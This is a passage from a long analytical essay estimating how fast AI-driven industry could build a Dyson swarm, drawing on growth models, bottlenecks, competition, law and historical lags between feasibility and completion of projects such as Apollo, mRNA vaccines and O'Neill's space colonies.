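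Sandberg later came to prefer that combination, with foil collectors in the style of statites. These are sails so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up against the Sun's gravity without orbiting. A perfect mirror must weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre to hover like this. A full sphere of such foil at Mercury's distance would weigh around 6 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, less than a tenth of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Sandberg concluded that the biggest asteroids would supply enough material, so Mercury would not have to be dismantled. Armstrong also said in 2018 that builders would probably use large asteroids.

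Mirrors a hundredth as heavy as those in the model would also help on Mercury. The builders would need only 1% of the planet, and the time required at 2,000 K would fall from 850 years to about 14. But nobody has made foil like this in bulk from asteroid or Mercury rock, and the foil would still have to carry a device that turns light into power or reflect light onto one.

The builders could also stop once their collectors caught 1% of the sunlight, about four years before the full swarm would be finished. Even after the losses assumed in the model, these collectors would supply about 60 billion times the power people use today. Stopping early would probably solve the heat problem if combined with lighter mirrors or refining in orbit. It wouldn't be enough on its own, because temperature falls only with the fourth root of power, so a hundredth of the power would bring 18,000 K down to about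 5,700 K.

The heat objection therefore rules out the last few years of the 31-year schedule on Mercury. But no known physical law prevents a swarm, and a civilisation that already had the right machines could still plausibly finish one in a few decades, or sooner if the machines were fast.

### What has to exist before the clock starts

The 31 years start once a square kilometre of panels, an automated mine, a refinery, a collector factory and a mass driver are all working. New collectors then send back power for more mining and launches. Armstrong called completing this loop "the main assumption", and said that without it nobody could take Mercury apart in any reasonable time. With only the original square kilometre of panels for power, launching Mercury's rock would take about 160 trillion years.

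The loop also has to be almost perfectly closed. A factory that made 99% of its own parts would be a remarkable achievement, but it would fall far short. Even if only one gram in every tonne of collector had to come from Earth, perhaps as computer chips, the swarm in the model would need about 165 trillion tonnes of imports, while the world's rockets lift a few thousand tonnes a year.

Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation assumes full automation and leaves out almost all of the machinery. It counts the collectors in the growth rate but gives the mines, refineries and launchers no mass. In the final year, those machines would have to handle more than a billion times as much material as people now extract on Earth in a year. Sandberg said his main headache, ahead of the energy and the waste heat, was how to decide how many of each machine to build at each moment. He wanted detailed modelling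 of how the machines would process the raw material.

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) concluded that a factory that could copy itself without any people was beyond existing technology, and that perhaps only a civilisation that already had a Dyson sphere would ever build one. Armstrong and Sandberg need such a factory to build the sphere in the first place. The 2021 paper instead proposes colonies that grow by making their own steel, aluminium, plastic and propellant, with astronauts guiding the work. AI that could do all the work of engineers and technicians would considerably weaken the paper's case against full automation, because the astronauts are there to make judgements and repairs, though the factory would still have to be built.

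A smaller proposal gives some idea of what less ambitious technology could do. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes satellites built on Mars and launched into orbit around it by electromagnetic accelerators. Its published version, *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm*, gives the number of satellites as more than 5.5 billion, enough to supply the 18.35 terawatts that the world used in 2019. Setting up the first equipment would take about four years, and reaching that level of power would take about fifty, counting from the first spacecraft. The swarm would then supply about one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output. The 2021 timetable had construction starting in the late 2030s and relied partly on a large spacecraft landing on Mars in 2024, which did not happen.

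Armstrong guessed that people could build the first square kilometre in perhaps 15 years "if the entire world felt like it". Adding the 36 years for the swarm gives about fifty years from decision to completion, not counting the time needed to invent the automated loop. Advanced AI could shorten every part of this. In *The Industrial Explosion*, for example, Forethought expects that physical labour on Earth could eventually double in days or weeks. But the five-year delay wasn't based on any estimate of what AI could do, so the model can't be used to work out how much shorter the delay would become. Epoch AI has called for studies that start from explicit assumptions about the number of AI workers, their speed and the machines they control. It could find only one public example, which was about solar power rather than Dyson swarms.

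Armstrong and Sandberg left the decision to build out of their calculation. They assumed that humanity had "a collective burning desire" to colonise the universe, and said that such a focus on one goal was unlikely in practice. People on Earth would have at least one strong reason to object, because a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block their sunlight. If somebody insisted on it, the collectors could turn edge-on whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun, which would reduce the swarm's power by about one part in seventy thousand.

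Newspapers reported the calculation without these conditions. Armstrong told his audience that, according to the *Daily Mail*, scientists aimed to begin such projects within 25 years. He said he didn't know who those scientists were.

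## How fast could AI-run industry grow, and would anyone let it?

The 31-year schedule for Mercury assumes a working factory at the start. Present industry is far too small to build a swarm and would have to grow many times over first, which would take up most of the execution lag. To estimate when AI would finish a swarm, a forecaster therefore also needs to know how fast industry could grow once machines do the work.

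Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Sun emits about 19 trillion times as much. The logarithm to base 2 gives the number of times the energy supply has to double:

log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 44

If the energy supply doubled every year, it would match the Sun's output after 44 years. If it doubled every month, this would take three years and eight months, and if it doubled every week, ten months.

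Large disagreements about the size of the project change the number of doublings very little. The billionfold growth that Christiano mentioned would take 30 doublings, even though it falls far short of a full swarm. But halving the doubling time halves the lag.

The calculation assumes a steady pace, although industry would have to expand beyond Earth quite early. Solar panels yield perhaps 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so panels on all the world's land would supply around 300 times present energy use, or about eight doublings. The other 36 would need collectors in space or a different source of energy, and there is no record of industrial growth in space to extrapolate from.

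### Forethought's three stages

In a rough research note published in May 2025, Forethought expects industry to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones that record their work and advise them as they go. Forethought estimates that workers would become about twice as productive, that better-run firms would triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. It rounds the product down to a tenfold gain. In the version posted on the forum LessWrong, it allows a few years for this. A tenfold gain is a little over three doublings, but it happens only once because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

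Robot factories come next, and their growth compounds because the machines make more machines. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Forethought estimates how fast the number of robots and other machines could double with today's hardware and unlimited AI labour. It compares the value that US manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its equipment, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to one.

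A second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of manual work a year pays for itself in five months. But a growing population of robots would also need new factories, and building those in weeks would be very expensive. After adjusting for this, and for savings on human engineers, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year. The main text of the note gives "the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". Over 44 doublings, a doubling time of three years instead of one would add 88 years.

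Forethought expects growth to speed up. Costs tend to fall as an industry gains experience, and Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Nanotechnology would eventually replace larger machines as the source of growth, because very small machines can copy themselves faster. Forethought bases its estimate of the top speed on animals with brains, since a machine that could rebuild the whole economy would need fairly complex behaviour. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

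If the energy supply starts at one doubling a year, speeds up after every three doublings, and never grows faster than the rats, it would reach the Sun's output in a little over nine years. Replacing three doublings with either end of Forethought's range changes that to six and a half or twelve years. These figures depend heavily on using the rats' growth rate as the limit. Epoch AI accepts the fruit fly as proof that physical things can double very fast, but calls it weak evidence about what AI could do. Flies and rats eat food that already contains most of the complicated molecules they need, whereas a factory has to start from ore.

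### Binder's input–output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, starts from government statistics instead in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). His main source is the US input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity used to make aluminium and the aluminium used to make aircraft. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. From these, Binder calculates how fast the whole system could grow if machines did all the work and all the output went into more capacity.

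The mathematics goes back to John von Neumann. When every industry grows at the same rate g, the output of the economy divides into three parts:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx becomes new equipment. K is the amount of equipment needed per unit of yearly output. The fastest sustainable growth rate is the largest g that solves the equation, and the doubling time is 0.69/g. In an economy with only one industry, $100 of factories that made $70 of new factories a year, after repairs, would double in about a year.

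Binder also estimates roughly a year for the United States. The present economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces old equipment. Extra factories would be useless without workers to run them.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of the technical posts behind Binder's essay, adds the costs of robots, computing, poorer ores and construction delays. With these included, the doubling time is between nine and fourteen months, depending on how many hours a week the machines run. In a pessimistic case, where robots cost ten times as much and need ten times the computing, it is just over two years at today's working hours. Over 44 doublings, that would add decades, though Binder plays this down in the essay, saying that a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly.

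Changing production methods could speed up growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* leaves out the offices and payroll departments that robots don't need, and replaces some long-lasting machines with cheaper ones, since a machine needn't last thirty years in an economy that doubles every year. It also reuses methods from as far back as 1947. American factories then used more workers and less machinery for the same output, so with free labour they could have copied themselves faster. The maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months, using only methods that industry has already tried.

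Below that, waiting for new equipment becomes the main obstacle. If a unit of equipment produces r units of new equipment a year, and each takes L years to come into use, then

g = r × e^(−gL)

The Mercury model follows the same equation. With r = 0.8 and a six-month delay, the doubling time is about fourteen months. Making the equipment ten times as productive shortens the doubling time only to three and a half months, because the delay hasn't changed.

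All these rates describe an economy that already makes the right things. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Building power stations also takes a lot of equipment. Binder therefore expects energy production to double about four years after AI can do human work, and again two years later. If it then doubled every year, the 44 doublings would take 48 years.

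### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is how long the source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. If this time is T, capacity can't grow at a rate faster than 1/T, even if all the energy goes into making more capacity, so the doubling time is at least 0.69 × T. Large solar farms currently have a payback time of around a year, so an economy that ran on them could not double in less than about eight months.

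In the solar power study that Epoch AI singled out, Binder estimates how short the energy payback time could become. His panels are thin plastic films that robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. They would last one year instead of 25, which is enough if newer panels soon outnumber them. With batteries and a thousand kilometres of power line, the system would repay the energy used to build it in about ten days. When he includes factories and production delays, he puts the shortest possible doubling time at about 16 days.

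That is almost exactly the pace needed to go from present energy use to a full swarm in two years, the gap Christiano accepted in 2023. But Binder was calculating the maximum growth rate, and only for energy. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips might take longer to multiply because their supply chains are longer. His panels also use a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at the necessary scale.

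The table applies the estimates to all 44 doublings, although neither Forethought nor Binder made them for industry in space.

| Basis | Doubling time | 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, robots and computing ten times as costly | just over 2 years | about 90 years |
| Today's methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 73 years |
| Today's methods, all output reinvested | 9–14 months | 32–52 years |
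| Older and cheaper methods | 4–8 months | 15–29 years |
| Learning from experience, no faster than rats | 1 year, falling to 6 weeks | 6½–12 years |
| Speed limit for thin-film solar power | 16 days | 2 years |

### Bottlenecks

The economists Jones and Tonetti also expect AI to accelerate growth, but very gradually. In an early version of their paper, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The reason is "weak links", tasks that people still do and that other tasks can't easily replace. These tasks hold back everything that depends on them, however fast the machines get. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation and warned that the numbers would probably change. In a 2026 version, they still argued that slowly improving human labour holds back growth.

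Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that remain. If humans still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of workers, and he expects somebody to have automated the last tasks by then. This is a good answer for the first few years, but a twentyfold increase is only a little over four doublings. Completing all 44 doublings with today's workforce would require people to do no more than about one part in 19 trillion of the work.

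The economists' disagreement is mostly about whether automation will be complete. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* says that forecasts of slow growth implicitly predict that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. Someone who expects AI to do 95% of jobs by some date is therefore not yet predicting anything close to a Dyson sphere.

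Engineers worry more about particular inputs. In the comments on the same post, one reader argued that the most advanced computer chips would probably be the main bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could build extra chip factories to make up for the delays. He conceded that he hadn't looked at this in detail, and that his tables might obscure the problem by counting chips as part of a larger industry. The reader still thought chips could plausibly become the bottleneck, perhaps at the fourth doubling instead of the first.

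Binder's solar panels would use up the known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from now. Seawater contains more iodine, and a different design might not need caesium, but somebody would have to develop it.

That would take experiments, and extra researchers can't always speed those up. The batteries in Binder's system need a catalyst that lasts for a year, but laboratories have run the catalyst for only hundreds of hours. A thousand laboratories could test a thousand catalysts at once, but each test would still take a year unless harsher conditions imitated the ageing well enough. Forethought accepts that some technologies may not advance any faster until there is more equipment for experiments.

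Kokotajlo is more optimistic. In an online discussion of nanotechnology, he guessed that a million superintelligent AIs with a cooperative country at their disposal would have about a 50% chance of developing some powerful form of it within a few years. They could do far more research than humanity has managed, and nobody knows how much is needed. He said he had made the number up, and thought his opponent had too. He was also unsure whether the AIs would run short of experimental data or of computing power for simulations.

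The first factory in space is a separate problem because space has no industries to supply it. On Earth, existing industries already make one another's equipment, so Binder doesn't need a single factory that can copy itself. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long-term future*, an essay about who might seize the Sun's energy, compared today's research on space mining to a medieval blacksmith and a self-copying factory in deep space to a gigafactory, but thought a research programme larger than Apollo could close the gap more quickly. An economy that had already doubled eight times could easily pay for such a programme, but it would still have to wait for spacecraft to arrive and tests to finish.

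Vasco Grilo, who shared Binder's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) on a forum, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has shown "very little about its likelihood". This seems right, because the tables are good evidence that American industry makes enough of its own equipment to double in about a year if machines could run it, but they provide no evidence about when machines will be able to run it or what the owners would do with the output.

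Kokotajlo has argued from history that people underestimate such changes. World output took roughly 600 years to double around 1600 and takes about 20 years now, so anyone in 1600 who extrapolated from recent progress would have been badly wrong. Another speed-up of the same size would cut the doubling time to eight months, although the last one took four centuries.

### Who would want forty-four doublings?

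A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked who would be "buying a car every other day" in an economy that doubled every month. The fastest growth rates do depend on people reinvesting everything in more machines. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months if they reinvest half, but expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another.

Ordinary consumption could probably justify only a fraction of the 44 doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. If everyone then wanted a hundred times as much, the total would be about ten. Somebody would need another reason for the remaining 34. Other readers suggested arms races, or attempts to remake the world to fit a religion. The first reader replied that these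 were very specific scenarios, and that people who predict monthly doublings don't usually include them in their forecasts.

*On Eating the Sun* proposes a more general reason, computation. It predicts that within 10,000 years, machines will have turned at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers, fuel and other equipment, which is more drastic than building a Dyson swarm. The essay argues that technology will keep improving until this is feasible, because useful inventions rarely get lost, and that further research will by then need enormous amounts of computing.

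The essay then considers two kinds of society. In one, rivals compete and those with more machines have an advantage, so they will want to use the Sun before anyone else. In the other, everyone acts together as a single agent and may be reluctant to do anything hard to reverse. The essay predicts that this second society would go ahead anyway, because it would want new technology soon and could convert the machines into something else later.

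The case for using the Sun is stronger for rivals than for a united society. Being able to convert the machines later answers one objection, but people would also have to want the extra computing more than they want the Sun. One commenter on *On Eating the Sun* thought that most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies, and that any government with some respect for their rights would leave the Sun alone. Another said people would hardly notice, since artificial light could replace sunlight on Earth using less than a billionth of the Sun's output. That figure is about right, because Earth receives one part in two billion.

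Some commenters thought delay would be the greater loss. One calculated that waiting two years would put about 200 galaxies permanently out of reach. Another asked whether anyone was doing anything with those galaxies. Someone also proposed using only a thousandth of the Sun, or other stars, and leaving the rest until everyone agreed.

A society that refused to dismantle the Sun might still build a Dyson swarm, because people would have less reason to object to it. A swarm leaves the Sun intact, and its builders could let Earth's share of the light through and stop at capturing 1% of the Sun's output. It is also a far smaller project. A commenter pointed out that pulling the Sun apart would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in around 20 million years.

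### Competition and restraint

Most people's preferences may not matter if rivals won't wait. Kokotajlo argues that anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that everyone with the technology would either race to grow or fall behind. He compares waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. The essay he was replying to suggested instead that a weaker country might overtake the leader by focusing on space while others concentrated on Earth.

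The shorter the doubling time, the further behind a delay leaves an economy. If two economies double every year and one starts a year late, it will be half the size of the other for as long as both keep up that rate. If they double every month, it will be 1/4,096 the size. Kokotajlo's claim that a year's gap would be decisive is therefore convincing for monthly doublings but doubtful for yearly ones. RAND, a research organisation that has modelled competition between two economies developing AGI, warns that governments could overreact to a temporary lead or underestimate a lasting one. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a similar distinction between nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks, and stealth bombers, which left America's rivals with slightly worse planes.

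A country that consumes more also falls behind. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the economy that reinvests everything produces about twice as much as the other. If this continued for ten years, it would produce about 55 times as much.

Binder concludes that regulation will slow the machines down but is very unlikely to stop them. If one American state bans them, builders can move to another. If the United States and China both give them up, they still have to prevent every other country from using them. Binder thinks some country would allow them, because any country that did would become far richer within a few years.

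This is a good reason to doubt a permanent worldwide ban, but one willing country might not be enough for a swarm. A country with 1% of the world's land could get about three times the energy humanity uses today by covering all of that land with solar panels. To grow much further, it would have to go into space, use another source of energy, or take land from others. Its rivals would expect this and could try to stop it while it was still small. A large swarm would also be hard to hide, because its waste heat would be detectable from Earth.

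In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to develop superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely. They call the situation a trust dilemma, because each side would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Industrial growth fits the trust dilemma less well, because cheap houses and machines are attractive even to a country with no rivals. But it is easier to check whether a country is building thousands of power stations than whether it is training a new AI.

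### Law and public refusal

According to *3 stages of competition for the long-term future*, building a Dyson swarm is currently legal. A footnote adds that many people think the Outer Space Treaty prohibits mining in space, because it forbids "national appropriation". The United States and Luxembourg disagree, and have passed laws that let companies keep what they extract. The treaty also requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so a private builder would need permission from at least one government. A government can withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice.

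Local opposition may be a bigger obstacle in the early years, when growth still depends on land, water and power lines. Residents of many American towns already campaign against new data centres, often because they worry about electricity bills and water use.

Those data centres are tiny compared with what it would take to double the world's energy supply even once. Public opposition has also kept countries from using profitable technologies for decades. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987 and has not opened one since, although neighbouring France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

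Binder says that a few years of slow adoption would be "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive. The delay could still be large compared with the execution lag if the doubling time is short. Five years of political delay would lengthen a 44-year project by about a ninth, but would more than triple the length of a two-year project.

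## How long have past projects taken to go from feasible to finished?

What happened to earlier proposals is the best evidence of how long people take to act on a new ability, and of how often they never do. We can't learn either from growth models.

### Rockets and satellites

In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can reach:

Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

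Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the rocket's mass with all its fuel and m₁ its mass once the fuel has gone. Staying in orbit takes a speed of about 8 kilometres a second. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at roughly 1 kilometre a second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 3,000 times as much full as empty, even ignoring gravity and air resistance. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres a second, which lowers the ratio to about six. Tsiolkovsky concluded that a rocket could reach space on liquid fuel but not on gunpowder.

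Epoch AI gives Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on spaceflight as an example of exploratory engineering that worked. The first rocket reached outer space 41 years later, when a German V-2 rose 176 kilometres in a test in June 1944 and fell back. If we count to the first satellite, which is closer to what Tsiolkovsky had in mind, the lag is 54 years.

In a February 1945 letter to a radio magazine, Arthur C. Clarke (1945) described three satellites that would each circle the Earth once a day and so stay above one spot. Together they could relay television to the whole planet. He thought this was "perhaps half a century ahead". That October he set out the idea at length in *Wireless World* (1945), and mentioned a report that the Germans had considered a similar project and thought it possible within fifty to a hundred years.

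Both estimates were too long, though by how much depends on what we count as finished. In American Heritage, Clarke dated the first realisation of his idea to December 1958, when a satellite broadcast a message from President Eisenhower. That was 13 years after he proposed it, but the satellite was in a low orbit and didn't stay above one spot. Epoch AI's figure of about 19 years fits the first satellite that did stay above one spot, in 1964. Clarke had proposed satellites over all three oceans, and those weren't in place until 1969.

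### O'Neill's space colonies

In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill argued that people could build cities in orbit "even with existing technology". He accepted that this would take new methods, but none "beyond the range of present-day knowledge". The first colony would house 10,000 people and could be ready in 1988. A larger one could follow in 1996, one for up to two million people in 2002, and one for up to 20 million in 2008. He assumed that after about 2014 each colony could build another in six years. In a February magazine article, O'Neill (1976) gave 1990 as the date for the first colony and said its inhabitants would pay for it by making satellites that supply the Earth with solar power.

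Nobody has started building one of O'Neill's space colonies. That alone doesn't show that his dates were wrong, because he called them the "earliest estimated" dates and made them depend on an early start. He was estimating when colonies could be built, so we have to ask whether they could have been built by then.

O'Neill's budget suggests that it didn't. The first colony would weigh 500,000 tonnes, and 98% of that would come from the Moon, thrown into space by an electric launcher. He put the cost at $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than Apollo's $33 billion. More than half of the colony's budget was for transport from Earth, at $425 a pound for freight to the colony. He expected rockets using the Space Shuttle's engines to reach that price. Adjusted for inflation, the Shuttle cost about ten times as much per pound, and it went only to low orbit. Commercial rockets have since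 brought prices down to roughly what O'Neill assumed, but there is still no mine or launcher on the Moon.

Congress also never funded one of O'Neill's space colonies. He presented his plans to US senators in January 1976, and Gizmodo, introducing a book about the episode, wrote that he "nearly convinced Congress".

### Apollo and the mRNA vaccine

In May 1961, Kennedy called for the United States to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and the first landing came eight years and two months later. That speed depended on money. At the peak, NASA received more than 4% of federal spending, and about 400,000 people worked on the project. The last crew left the Moon in 1972, after Congress had cut the budget, and nobody has landed there since.

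Moderna's Covid vaccine was faster still, taking eleven months from design to authorisation. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design on 13 January 2020, days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Britain had authorised a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech two weeks earlier. Trials took up most of the eleven months. The largest Moderna trial had 30,000 volunteers, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch Covid. Governments saved time by paying for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

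The vaccine's eleven months and Tsiolkovsky's 41 years are measured from different stages, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Tsiolkovsky showed that spaceflight was possible but couldn't have told anyone how to build the engine, whereas Moderna already knew how to make an mRNA vaccine. For mRNA medicine, the equivalent of Tsiolkovsky's equation is perhaps a 1990 experiment in which researchers injected mRNA into mice and the animals' muscles made the protein it coded for.

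The table uses the same stages for every case, but the dates for know-how are partly a matter of judgement. For the V-2, I used October 1942, when a test rocket reached 84.5 kilometres. For the stationary satellite, I used 1959, when engineers at Hughes Aircraft designed one light enough for existing rockets. For the Moon landing, I used July 1962, when NASA chose its method.

| Project | Possibility | Know-how | Completion | Execution lag | Main cause of the lag |
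|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket into space | 1903 | October 1942 | June 1944 | under 2 years | The army wanted a weapon and had no need for height |
| Stationary communication satellite | 1945 | 1959 | August 1964 | 5 years | Two years to get funding, then a failed first satellite |
| Moon landing | 1903 | July 1962 | July 1969 | 7 years | Building and testing the rocket and spacecraft |
| mRNA Covid vaccine | 1990 | January 2020 | December 2020 | 11 months | Clinical trials |
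| Space colony | 1974 | not yet | not started | unknown | Launch prices, no industry on the Moon, nobody to pay |

In all four finished cases, the wait for know-how was much longer than the execution lag. That wait ranged from 14 years for the satellite to 59 for the Moon landing. This is encouraging for anyone who expects AI to speed up such projects, since AI would probably speed up research most.

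But these are all small projects compared with a Dyson swarm. Each counts as finished after one flight, one satellite, one landing or one regulator's approval of a vaccine. Vaccinating half the world's population took about another year after that approval, even with several other vaccines available. Building a swarm is more like vaccinating the population than getting a vaccine approved, since most of the work is making the same thing again and again.

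### The proposals nobody remembers

People remember Tsiolkovsky and Clarke because they turned out to be right. Epoch AI admits it chose its examples to make a point, and that the record might look far worse if we could see all the failed attempts.

This affects any lag we calculate from famous cases. Suppose three of ten proposals are finished, after 10, 15 and 20 years, and the other seven never are. The average lag among the successes is 15 years, but a new proposal of the same kind has only a 30% chance of being finished within 20 years. O'Neill's colony belongs in the record as a lag of at least 52 years, because leaving it out for lack of an end date would make the finished projects look typical.

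The famous cases also have a smaller bias in the other direction. They leave out some very short lags, because nobody remembers a proposal as foresight when a company sells the product the next year.

### Japan's record of its own forecasts

One way to avoid both biases is to write down a long list of forecasts and check all of them later. Japan has done this since 1971. About every five years, its government asks experts when they expect each of hundreds of developments in science and technology over the next thirty years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which the experts see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again.

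Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reviews the first five surveys, which covered about 4,300 topics between 1971 and 1992, many of them more than once. At the end of 2009, panels of experts judged that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. Yokoo notes that the share that had not come true, about 30%, did not shrink with time. Some of those topics were too hard to achieve in a few decades, and others had become pointless.

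The 70% includes topics that came true late, so one that experts expected in 1985 counts as a success even if it arrived in 2005. The panels often couldn't say in which year something had come true, so they did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones.

Much of the 70% also consists of partial successes. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research organisation, gives the results twenty years after each survey. Experts judged 28% of the first survey's topics fully realised by then, but only 10% of the fifth's. This is partly because later surveys had more topics about widespread use, and it is hard to say how wide is enough. The first survey also had many more easy topics. Experts expected about a quarter of its topics to be realised fairly soon, compared with less than 2% of the fifth's.

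The results were good in health, the environment and life science, and worst in energy and transport. In the fifth survey, experts had expected 46 life-science topics to come true only after 2010, yet 29 of them had at least partly done so by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics were early. Just before scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, the experts had also predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would take until 2015.

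Technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall, and accounted for more than three quarters of the failures in medicine. For example, experts in the 1977 survey predicted that we would be able to prevent cancer from spreading through the body in 1993, and the date has been pushed later in every survey since. But in space, energy, transport and construction, cost was also a major obstacle, and sometimes the most common one. Experts had expected deep-sea metal mining by 2006, but it failed because of cost. A Dyson swarm would be both an energy project and a space project, so the average success rate probably overstates its chances.

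The institute later also assessed the surveys of the 1990s, in *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). The assessment covered 1,596 topics, including 147 from the fifth survey that the earlier panels had judged unrealised. Researchers looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, asked a network of experts about unclear cases, and had specialists make the final judgements. Again, about 70% of the topics had come true at least partly. A topic could be rated "partly" realised if it was badly defined but had happened to some extent, so vague forecasts were less likely to be counted as failures.

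### Why solar farms finish on budget and nuclear plants don't

The Japanese surveys include things that nobody ever tried to build. The largest collection of data on projects that somebody did decide to build comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies big projects at Oxford and Copenhagen. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types. It measures each overrun, after removing inflation, against the estimate made at the final decision to invest.

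| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

In *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of big projects finish both on budget and on time. Only 0.5% of all big projects do so and also deliver the benefits their planners promised.

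*Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg 2021) attributes the differences to repetition. A solar or wind farm consists of many copies of the same unit, so builders can learn from each one and improve the next. The owners can also use the first units while the rest are being built, whereas a nuclear reactor that is 95% complete produces no power. Tesla built its Nevada battery factory in blocks, began making products there within about a year of breaking ground, and had finished only three of the planned 21 blocks when the factory officially opened.

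Flyvbjerg's example of a failure is Monju, a Japanese prototype reactor. Construction began in 1986, and a fire shut the plant down in 1995, a few months after it opened. Japan closed it for good in 2016, after spending about $12 billion on it and reportedly getting one hour of electricity.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also argue that repetition reduces the risk of disasters. They fit the large overruns to a distribution in which the chance that a project costs more than x times its budget is proportional to x^(−α). An overrun twice as large is about one-sixth as likely for solar, wind, transmission lines and pipelines together (α = 2.63), but about half as likely for everything else (α = 0.97). When α is below 1, the distribution's average is infinite, and past projects give little idea of how bad the next one could be.

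This test is weaker than it looks, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no independent measure of how modular a project is. They classed the four project types with the lowest overruns as modular, so that group was bound to do well. Pipelines also make up 437 of the group's 612 projects, so we can infer less about solar panels from the result than one might think. The ranking does have some separate support. Laura Hurley describes a Boston University study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, which on average cost 40% more than planned and finished almost two years late. Nuclear plants again did worst, and solar and transmission lines did best.

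A Dyson swarm would have many identical collectors, so it would be closer to a solar farm than to the Monju reactor. The time needed for the first automated mine and factory on Mercury would be harder to estimate, because nobody would have built one before. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes the same difficulty for fusion, where planners want to correct their estimates using past projects but have no past fusion plants to use.

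The good record of solar farms also leaves out most of the history of solar power, because Flyvbjerg measures each project from the decision to invest until it opens. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical solar cell in 1954, and seventy years later solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity. Panels were easy to install throughout that time, but for most of it few people wanted them because they were too expensive.

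### Which delays would abundant AI labour remove?

The builders of past projects had to wait for skilled workers, money, permission and customers. Some of these would no longer be scarce in a world with advanced AI, so we can't simply assume the same delays there.

The clearest way AI could shorten such projects is by supplying skilled labour. If AI could do the work of engineers and scientists, a new Apollo programme would not have to recruit and train most of its 400,000 people, although it would need robots to replace the welders. AI could also solve many of the technical problems that held up the Japanese topics, at least where progress doesn't depend on slow experiments.

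Salaries made up about a quarter of O'Neill's budget for the first colony. If AI had done all that work for free, the colony would still have cost about $23 billion. Most of the rest was for transport, but the price of a launch is largely the wages of the people who build and operate the rocket. AI would therefore lower the total much more if it did the work at every step of the supply chain than if it only replaced the colony's own staff.

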